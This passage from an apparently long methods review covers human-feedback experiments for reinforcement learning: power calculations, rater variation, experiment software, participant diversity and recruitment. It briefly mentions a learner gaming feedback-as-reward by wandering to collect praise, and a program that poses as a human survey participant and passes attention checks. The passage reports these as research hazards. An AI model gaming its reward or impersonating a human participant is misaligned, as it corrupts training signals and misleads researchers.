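"Improving" is 1 for the improving dog and 0 for the steady one. Person i is more lenient than average by aᵢ and responds to improvement more strongly than average by bᵢ. The study of disguised AI partners used a model of this form to allow each participant a different starting level and rate of change. But we can estimate bᵢ only if each person rates both kinds of dog more than once, which may let them guess the purpose of the experiment.

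Ignoring differences between people makes results look more certain than they are. If ten people each give 50 ratings, and a fifth of the variation comes from stable differences between them, the 500 ratings estimate the average only about as precisely as 500/(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 46 independent ratings would.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference models for comparisons that have a separate parameter for how consistently each person chooses. It also describes methods for selecting the comparisons and people that would give the learner the most information about the reward. To test a preference model, an experimenter should instead select pairs for which rival models predict different choices.

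Clustering can suggest types of trainer that researchers had not written a formula for, such as the people in the 2015 dog experiment who rewarded any step onto the path. But a clustering algorithm will divide people into groups even if they vary smoothly. Groups based on the first half of a session are more convincing if they predict what people do in the second half.

Excluding raters can affect results as much as the choice of model. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Such a filter is risky in research on policy-dependent feedback, because a trainer whose standards rise will rate the same step differently early and late, and will look inconsistent. A fair test of consistency would repeat a step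 only when the histories before it are identical.

### A worked design with two groups

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether professional animal trainers respond to improvement less strongly than people who have never trained an animal. Half of each group sees the improving dog and half sees the steady one, which makes four cells. Each participant watches two episodes, then rates each step of the third. The main measure is the rating of the first step to the left.

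The 2017 results provide a starting point for the number of participants. The mean ratings were +9.8 for the improving dog and −18.3 for the steady one, a gap of 28.1 points. The standard deviations of 22.2 and 24.6 combine to about 23.4. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap² = 2 × 7.84 × 23.4² / 28.1² ≈ 11 people.

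The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve, for the 5% level and the 80% chance. An exact calculation for small samples gives 12.

Detecting a difference between the groups is much harder. If the gap is 28.1 points among the novices and half that among the professionals, the difference to detect is 14.05 points. Halving the target quadruples the required number. The calculation also has to allow for random error in four averages instead of two, which doubles it again:

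n = 4 × 7.84 × 23.4² / 14.05² ≈ 87 people per cell.

| Aim | Size in points | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the 2017 gap | 28.1 | 11 | 22 |
| Detect a gap half that size | 14.05 | 44 | 88 |
| Show that any gap is under 10 points, if there is none | 10 | 94 | 188 |
| Detect a difference between the groups' gaps | 14.05 | 87 | 348 |

Eleven people per condition is therefore a bare minimum. With so few, the 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points either side of the estimate, so a result of zero would not rule out a large effect. The 2017 estimate is also uncertain. If that experiment had about 17 people per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 44 points. Two of the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 39% and 55% of participants. At those rates, the experimenter would have to recruit between about 570 and 770 people to keep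 348.

The calculation also treats ratings as a single bell curve, which the 2017 data probably were not. The improving dog's median rating was +24, far above its mean of +9.8. A mixture of two groups would produce a similar gap. Suppose two-thirds of people give ratings around +25 and one-third around −20, with a standard deviation of 6.5 within each group. The overall mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 22, close to the published figures, but only about one person in 25 would give a rating within five points of the mean.

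A sample of 11 from this mixture is unreliable, because in about one study in eight most of the participants would belong to the smaller camp. A larger sample solves that problem, but a comparison of means still can't show why the means differ. If the professionals' mean for the improving dog were −4, the share who praise it might have dropped from 67% to 35%, or just as many might praise it but with ratings of around +4 instead of +25. These cases call for different algorithms. In the first, the learner should infer which kind of trainer it has, while in the second it only needs to give more weight to faint praise.

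MacGlashan and colleagues compared their groups with tests based on the rank order of ratings, which do not assume a bell curve. The formulas above do not give the power of these tests. A better way to plan the study is to simulate thousands of data sets from several plausible mixtures, run the intended analysis on each and count how often it detects the difference between groups. The report should give the means and the shares of participants who praised, punished and did neither.

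### Software for running the experiment

Researchers used to build a new interface for almost every study. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) provides a configurable one. Participants can rate clips with a slider, drag them into order, correct an action, give a demonstration or highlight part of the image, and the experimenter can switch each option on or off. The program stores all feedback in a common format, with the time and an anonymous code for each user.

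RLHF-Blender can work with a live learner, but its developers prefer recordings of agents with different skill levels. It can choose clips at random, show increasingly skilled agents to imitate training, or switch selection methods partway through. This would suit the dog experiment, since one group could see rising skill and another constant skill before both judged the same clip. The program can also check a participant's reliability by repeating clips or including some with a known reward. Its developers had not tested it in a large user study when they published it.

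Metz and colleagues also propose a simple formula for the reliability of feedback, which adds up separate contributions from the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training and other factors. Because it only adds separate contributions, the formula can't represent interactions between factors, such as professionals becoming more reliable as the learner improves while novices do not. The two-group design above tests for this kind of interaction.

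NiceWebRL, another platform, lets researchers build online experiments in Python from stages for instructions, questions and interaction with a simulated world. It saves each participant's progress, so a lost connection need not end the session. It works only with environments written for Jax, a library for fast computation. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system that connects to common learning environments and recruitment services. One planned use is for a person to give timed rewards to a program in a maze. The system is also meant to support several people and several learners at once, whereas the older HIPPO Gym handles only one learner. SHARPIE was under development when the paper was written, and some of its features were still only planned.

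Good records matter whichever platform a researcher uses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lost the data from participants they had excluded from one experiment, and could no longer report how many there were.

### From the grid to a complex task

The alternatives are easy to calculate in a grid task, but a result that holds only for a dog on a ten-tile grid is of little use to someone who trains robots. The experimenter can move to a harder task as long as the contrast between conditions stays the same. In policy-dependence research, that means showing people the same behaviour after different histories.

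Carvalho and colleagues describe a study of how people reuse what they have learned when they get a new goal, which carried a contrast from one setting to another in this way. Participants first learned routes that passed within sight of an object, and later had to reach that object. The researchers ran the test in a maze and then in Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, where participants saw only part of a large world. In both, people tended to reuse a familiar route even when it was not the best one. Because both tests arranged the old route and new goal in the same way, the second result could count as a replication of the first.

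The robot arm that pushes a box of medication would be suitable for the next experiment on feedback. Hilpert and colleagues saved a copy of the arm's policy after every 1,000 steps of training, which gave them recordings at many levels of skill. An experimenter could choose one clip of mediocre pushing as the critical behaviour. Some participants would first see clips from a much earlier copy, while others would see clips from a copy about as good as the one in the critical clip. Everyone would then rate the critical clip.

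Viewers may not notice the difference in skill, so the experimenter should first ask a separate group to estimate how much the arm has learned in each set of clips. The experimenter also can't calculate the action values by hand, but can estimate them by running the saved policy many times from the start of the critical clip with its opening movements fixed, and many times without fixing them. The difference between the average returns is an estimate of the advantage of those movements. This estimate uses the programmer's reward function, but participants may care about other things, such as how smoothly the arm moves. The prediction that the same clip receives more praise after worse behaviour does not depend on that reward function, so it is safer to test first.

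## Do different groups train differently, and whom should a study recruit?

Many participants in these experiments were students, crowd workers or computing specialists. Taylor and colleagues argue that methods tested on such people may not work for others. They recommend recruiting people who vary in age, gender, education, gaming experience, exposure to technology, knowledge of AI and views about it.

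They base this on three earlier findings. In one of their own studies, people's interest in a robotics task was related to their gender and to how the researchers had described the task. In another, gaming experience was related to how people flew a drone. A third study, by other researchers, found that roboticists and non-roboticists demonstrated tasks differently, which affected how well some algorithms learned. None of these findings concerns praise or blame, so they are a good reason to look for group differences in evaluative feedback but not evidence that such differences exist.

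Taylor and colleagues built HIPPO Gym to make larger studies easier. Participants open a link in a web browser, and a server connects the page to the learner and its task. The researcher can change the page's buttons and displays without rewriting its code. They can also start the experiment on Amazon's cloud with a single command and recruit through Mechanical Turk. This makes it practical to test hundreds of people, but a larger sample is not necessarily more varied, because it still leaves out people who never take part in online studies.

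### Who takes part now

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models. Of the 22 studies with participants other than the authors, 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough information about participants' gender, ethnicity or education. Eighteen of the 22 reported the number of participants. The median was 19 and the maximum was 143, in the delivery-game study by Knox and colleagues.

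Muslimani and Taylor's experiment had 16 participants, nine men and seven women. Three were between 50 and 70 years old, and the rest were 30 or younger. Three had no university degree, and three came from outside computing.

The participants compared two-second clips of a program learning to swing a pole upright and balance it. Seven people judged a simple pendulum and 12 judged a pole attached to a moving cart, with three people judging both. The researchers were testing a way to save people's time. Before anyone gave feedback, they trained the reward model on random behaviour, all labelled with the lowest possible reward. In both tasks, this improved either the speed of learning or the final performance.

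They then compared the results by group and found no significant differences, which they called encouraging for use with diverse populations. The table shows the average area under the learning curve, in thousands. A higher number means the program learned faster or better.

| Groups compared | Cart and pole | Published p | Pendulum | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 8.7 / 11.8 | 0.085 | 8.6 / 10.1 | 0.331 |
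| Aged 18–30 / 50–70 | 10.1 / 10.9 | 0.313 | 8.6 / 10.6 | 0.318 |
| No degree / degree | 6.2 / 11.0 | 0.794 | 7.7 / 10.2 | 0.742 |
| Outside computing / computing | 8.3 / 10.2 | 0.183 | 7.7 / 10.2 | 0.258 |

Some of the gaps are large. With the cart, programs trained by women scored 26% lower than those trained by men, and programs trained by people without a degree scored 43% lower than those trained by graduates. Combining the published confidence intervals for women and men gives a range for the true gap, from women's programs scoring about 500 points higher to their scoring about 6,600 points lower. The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with a difference of more than half the men's average.

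The p-values are also hard to interpret. For the pendulum, the last two rows have the same averages, probably because the same people were in both minority groups. Yet the p-values are 0.742 and 0.258, which add up to 1, as they would if the two tests were one-sided and in opposite directions. The education test was apparently for whether people without a degree did better, so its high p-value is weak evidence about whether they did worse.

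The groups were too small for any statistical test to reliably detect a difference between them unless it was very large. When three people are compared with 13, the observed difference must be about 1.4 standard deviations to be significant. The true difference would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations, roughly the gap in height between men and women, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The actual tests had even less power because not everyone did both tasks.

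The experiment's instructions also explained which clips were better, for example those in which the pole swung higher, so people had little room to differ. The table shows how well the programs learned, so it might not show differences in feedback that didn't affect the result.

### Do some people's abilities make them better trainers?

Two studies from Duke University looked at individual abilities instead of groups. The first, *GUIDE* (2024) by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, collected the scores that *Pref-GUIDE* later turned into comparisons. Its 50 trainers had no prior knowledge of the algorithm or the games (Bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze, and hide-and-seek).

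Instead of pressing buttons, the trainer moves the mouse over a window, and its position gives a score at every step. GUIDE shifts each score back by a fixed delay, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other games. It then adds the score f to the game's own reward:

r = r_game + f.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the discounted sum of the reward r, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. After the trainer leaves, the network that has learned to predict their scores supplies the scores for another ten minutes.

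GUIDE therefore treats feedback as reward, and its network models that feedback as a fixed function of state and action. One danger of this approach is that a program can gain reward by wandering around to collect praise, as the dog did in the garden. The maze games prevent this because each step subtracts 1 from the reward and the highest score a trainer can give is 1, so even the highest score only cancels the penalty.

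Before the training, participants took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, solved two kinds of puzzle with rotated shapes, and identified a maze from a video. The 15 people with the best overall scores trained better programs than the average for all 50.

This comparison understates the difference between the best 15 and the other 35, because the group of 50 includes the best 15. For example, if the programs of the best 15 succeed 80% of the time and those of the other 35 succeed 60%, the average for all 50 is 66%. The comparison would then show a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

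The paper also reports a Pearson correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001) between people's test ranking and their programs' performance. This figure is wrong, because a Pearson correlation cannot be greater than 1. If the p-value is right and all 50 people were included, the correlation was about 0.45, which would mean that the tests account for about a fifth of the variation in performance. A misplaced decimal point is unlikely, because a correlation of 0.7522 would give a p-value far below 0.001. The printed number may be the slope of a regression line, which can have any value.

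*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) used the same games and tests, also with 50 people, to demonstrate a new research platform. Its trainers clicked "positive" and "negative" buttons to teach a version of Deep TAMER. They spent five minutes on Bowling and ten on each of the other games.

Again, people with higher test scores tended to train better programs, but the overall relationship was significant only in the treasure hunt (p < 0.01). Success in that game was related to scores on the shape puzzles and on predicting the ball's movement, while success in hide-and-seek was related to reaction time. The researchers removed outliers and left out the maze test, on which nearly everyone did equally well. About 24 correlations between tests and games remained, of which one would be significant by chance on average. The researchers draw no general conclusion. The two studies came from the same laboratory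 at about the same time and may have shared participants, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The result for reaction time may reflect the algorithms more than the trainers. GUIDE's developers chose its delays after trying the games. If a trainer takes 1.5 seconds to respond in hide-and-seek, GUIDE links each score to a moment half a second after the one they were judging. In the CREW experiment, the learner looked back only one second in the maze games, so a slower response would miss the right moment. A slow trainer might judge the game well and still get a poor program. Measuring each person's delay before training would be fairer than recruiting people with fast reactions.

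GUIDE shows such failures in a useful way, by plotting the percentage of trainers whose programs reached a given score in each game. This graph shows how many people the method worked for, which an average can hide if a few people trained excellent programs. In the two maze games, more people reached the higher scores with GUIDE than with the version of Deep TAMER.

### Children, older adults and people from different countries

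Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, recruited 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children. Each visitor taught a TAMER program to play a version of Super Mario by pressing keys for reward and punishment. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which describes the same study in more detail, reports that the visitors were aged 6 to 72, came from more than 27 countries and trained the program for up to 15 minutes.

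The researchers randomly assigned visitors to four groups. Two groups could see how their program ranked against the programs that relatives or friends were training in the same room. The researchers also told one of these two groups, and one of the other two, to use facial expressions, although the program learned only from the keys.

Competition slightly increased the amount of feedback when visitors used only the keys (p = 0.05, effect size 0.10 out of a maximum of 1). Among visitors who also used facial expressions, the increase was smaller and not significant (p = 0.15). Neither comparison of performance was significant (p = 0.30 and 0.21), although Li and colleagues conclude that competition also led to better-trained programs.

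The paper also reports that these effects differed between children and adults and between males and females, but it gives no figures. The study is good evidence that TAMER can learn from children, but it doesn't show whether children praise more, wait longer or use silence differently than adults do.

Its exclusions also matter for comparing ages. The researchers removed 63 people, including five without parental consent and three who had never played Super Mario and could not judge the program's play. Most of the others had misunderstood the instructions, switched rapidly between positive and negative feedback, or interrupted their relatives. If young children did these things more often, the remaining children would be unusually like adults. Removing people who didn't know the game made sense in a test of the interface, but a study of gaming experience would need to keep them.

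Recruiting families also complicates the statistics, because two siblings who train side by side may copy each other, compete or hear the same remark from a parent. Their feedback therefore provides less information than feedback from two strangers, and the analysis has to account for each person's family.

Muslimani and Taylor's evidence on older trainers comes from only three people. The most relevant evidence on specialists still comes from the dog trainers, who tended to withhold praise where crowd workers scolded. However, the two groups also differed in pay and recruitment.

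Research on language models provides more data on people from different countries. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers from 1 to 100. The 8,011 conversations covered subjects the researchers expected people to disagree about, such as politics and values. Which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted.

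Participants chose what to talk about, so two people who rated the same model differently had usually read different answers. Part of any difference between countries may reflect the questions people asked. The sample is also too small for most countries to separate national differences from individual ones. An even spread would give only 20 people per country, and the United States and Britain supplied far more than their share. To find out whether people in two countries judge behaviour differently, researchers would need to show larger groups the same behaviour.

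Disagreement between groups also affects how a learner should combine their feedback. If 40 of 50 trainers are young and prefer a fast robot, and the other 10 are old and prefer a slow one, a vote like the one in *Pref-GUIDE* will always favour speed, even though the older trainers have not made a mistake.

### Where to find participants

*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared five sources of participants for online surveys. People from the recruitment services Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers than people from Mechanical Turk, the Qualtrics panel or a university's student pool. Each useful respondent cost about $2 on Prolific or CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics. The students cost nothing but took the longest to recruit.

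These results come from questionnaires, so the ranking might differ in a game where participants have to watch a learner for half an hour. The table adds other groups that a study of feedback might need. Its entries on bias and dropout are mostly expectations that an experimenter should check.

| Pool | Access | Reason to take part | Likely bias | Who may drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Cheap, but limited by the academic year | Course credit | Young, educated, used to games | People who already have enough credit |
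| Crowd workers | Hundreds within days | Pay and bonuses | Used to studies, alert to what earns a bonus | People whose learner improves slowly |
| Online panels | Fast, with quotas for age, sex or country | Pay | Comfortable with computers and surveys | People with slow connections or unsuitable devices |
| Museum visitors | Good for children and families, but needs staff on site | Curiosity | Interested in science, influenced by companions | Young children and families in a hurry |
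| Animal trainers | Through clubs, schools and forums | Interest in training | Loyal to a particular method | People who find the virtual animal unrealistic |
| Other specialists, such as nurses | Through employers, slow and expensive | Professional interest, or a manager's request | Chosen by the employer, perhaps keen on technology | People with the heaviest workloads |

The best pool to recruit depends on the question. An online panel is a sensible choice for testing whether history changes people's ratings at all, because the experimenter can randomly assign the histories. Bias in the pool may then limit whom the result applies to, but it does not create the difference between conditions. When a study compares pools, it can't randomly assign people to them, so bias in either pool could create the difference.

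Dropout can also hide a difference between groups. If people leave when their learner improves slowly, as some may have done in the rat experiment, the group that suits the algorithm least will lose the most members. The groups will then look more alike than they are.

### When a language model takes part instead

Online participants can also use a language model to do the task for them. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Westwood built a program that completed surveys while posing as a person (*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, 2025). It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing them is no longer good evidence that a participant is human.

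Participants would find it harder to delegate rating a moving dog than answering a questionnaire, but a program with access to the screen and mouse could do the rating. Its feedback would probably be more consistent than a person's, with fewer missed steps and no sign of fatigue.

Such responses would also hide differences between groups. If 30% of the participants in each group used the same model, whose feedback didn't depend on the dog's history, a true gap of 28 points between the improving and steady dogs would shrink to about 20. To detect the smaller gap equally well, the experimenter would need about twice as many people (1/0.7² ≈ 2). If only the crowd workers used a model, the study could find a difference between crowd workers and animal trainers where none existed.

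The experimenter can reduce this risk by running some sessions in person or over video for every group and comparing them with the unsupervised ones. Records of mouse movements and reaction times may help identify automated responses, although a program can imitate human movements and timing. It is also worth asking participants afterwards whether they used any help, as long as they are paid even if they say yes.

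Researchers can also replace participants with language models on purpose. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes programs based on interviews with real people. The programs matched these people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they took it twice, two weeks apart. If someone gave the same answer to 80 out of 100 questions both times, the program would match 68. The correlation between the programs' results and people's was 80% on personality tests but only 66% in economic games, where people make decisions instead of describing themselves.

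Giving feedback to a learner is more like playing the games than answering the survey, and it also depends on timing and attention. Simulated participants could help an experimenter find confusing instructions or estimate how many people to recruit. But researchers cannot use them to find out whether retired nurses give feedback differently from students unless they have already observed enough of both groups to check the simulation. Interviewing every person first also removes much of the saving from simulation.

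### A recruitment plan

When choosing whom to recruit, it is better to start from an assumption that an algorithm makes and look for people whose feedback is likely to violate it. A list of demographic categories is a poor starting point because there are too many to compare and few lead to a prediction.

| Trait to vary | Assumption it tests | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Everyone's feedback arrives after the same delay | Slow responders' feedback lands on the wrong step more often |
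| Animal-training experience | Silence carries no information | Trainers are silent more often after wrong steps than after right ones |
| Gaming experience | Everyone's labels are equally accurate | Beginners give more wrong labels in an unfamiliar game |
| Knowledge of reinforcement learning | People do not foresee how a learner will exploit praise | Specialists create fewer positive cycles |

Wherever possible, the experimenter should measure a trait directly instead of inferring it from a person's group. Older adults may respond more slowly on average, but some will be faster than many students. The experimenter can measure each person's speed with a one-minute reaction test, then check whether age makes any difference beyond that. If it does not, designers can adjust the delay for each person and ignore their age.

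A study that compares professional animal trainers with beginners should recruit both groups in the same way. For example, the experimenter could ask each trainer to invite a client who is about to start training a first pet. Both would come through the same contact, receive the same pay, and be interested in animals, and they would tend to live in the same area. This removes several possible explanations for a difference in how the groups train, though others remain, since people who become trainers may always have been more patient. Clients may pick up their trainer's methods, so the experimenter should recruit them before their first lesson.

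**Studies should set a quota for each group they compare.** If one panel member in a hundred is a professional trainer, a random sample of 350 will contain only three or four. Equal groups also give a more precise comparison for the same number of people. Two groups of eight are as precise as about 26 people split in the same proportions as Muslimani and Taylor's 13 and three. The two-by-two dog experiment needed about 87 people in each cell, so most researchers can recruit enough people to compare only two or three groups properly. A varied sample is still useful for finding problems, as long as researchers don't use its small groups to test for differences.

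**All participants should get the same task, instructions and checks**, including the same screen size, practice time and bonus. If some participants need a translation or larger text, a pilot study should test whether the change affects the ratings. Comprehension checks must also be equally fair to everyone. A question that assumes knowledge of video games would exclude beginners, whom the study needs. The experimenter can explain the task again to people who fail, instead of excluding them, and record how many attempts each person needed.

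**Groups may use the same rating scale differently.** To check for this, everyone could rate a few steps by unfamiliar dogs before the main task, including an obviously good step, an obviously bad one and one that makes no difference. Suppose the beginners give the good step +40 and the bad one −40, while the professionals give +20 and −20. In the main task, the beginners rate the improving dog 28 points above the steady one, and the professionals rate it 14 points above. Each gap is 35% of the range that group used for the practice steps (28/80 and 14/40), so the professionals may respond to improvement as strongly as the beginners but avoid the ends of the slider, which would explain why their gap is half as large in points.

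The experimenter should compare how each group orders the steps in the practice ratings, how far apart it rates them, and which point it treats as neutral. If only the distances differ, and by a constant factor, dividing by each group's range is reasonable. If the order differs, the groups disagree about what good behaviour is, and no rescaling will make their ratings equivalent. A different neutral point matters for an algorithm such as Advise, which uses only the sign of the feedback. If professionals give an acceptable step −5 because it could have been better, Advise will treat that step as wrong.

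**A study should report its results for each group.** It should give the number of people in each group who were invited, started, finished and stayed in the analysis, with the reasons for any exclusions. It should also give the size of each difference between groups, with its confidence interval.

Even a real difference between groups may be of little use for predicting how the next trainer will behave. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation, a randomly chosen member of the higher group will score above a randomly chosen member of the lower one only about 64% of the time. After a few minutes of feedback, a trainer's own behaviour would predict their later feedback better than their occupation would.
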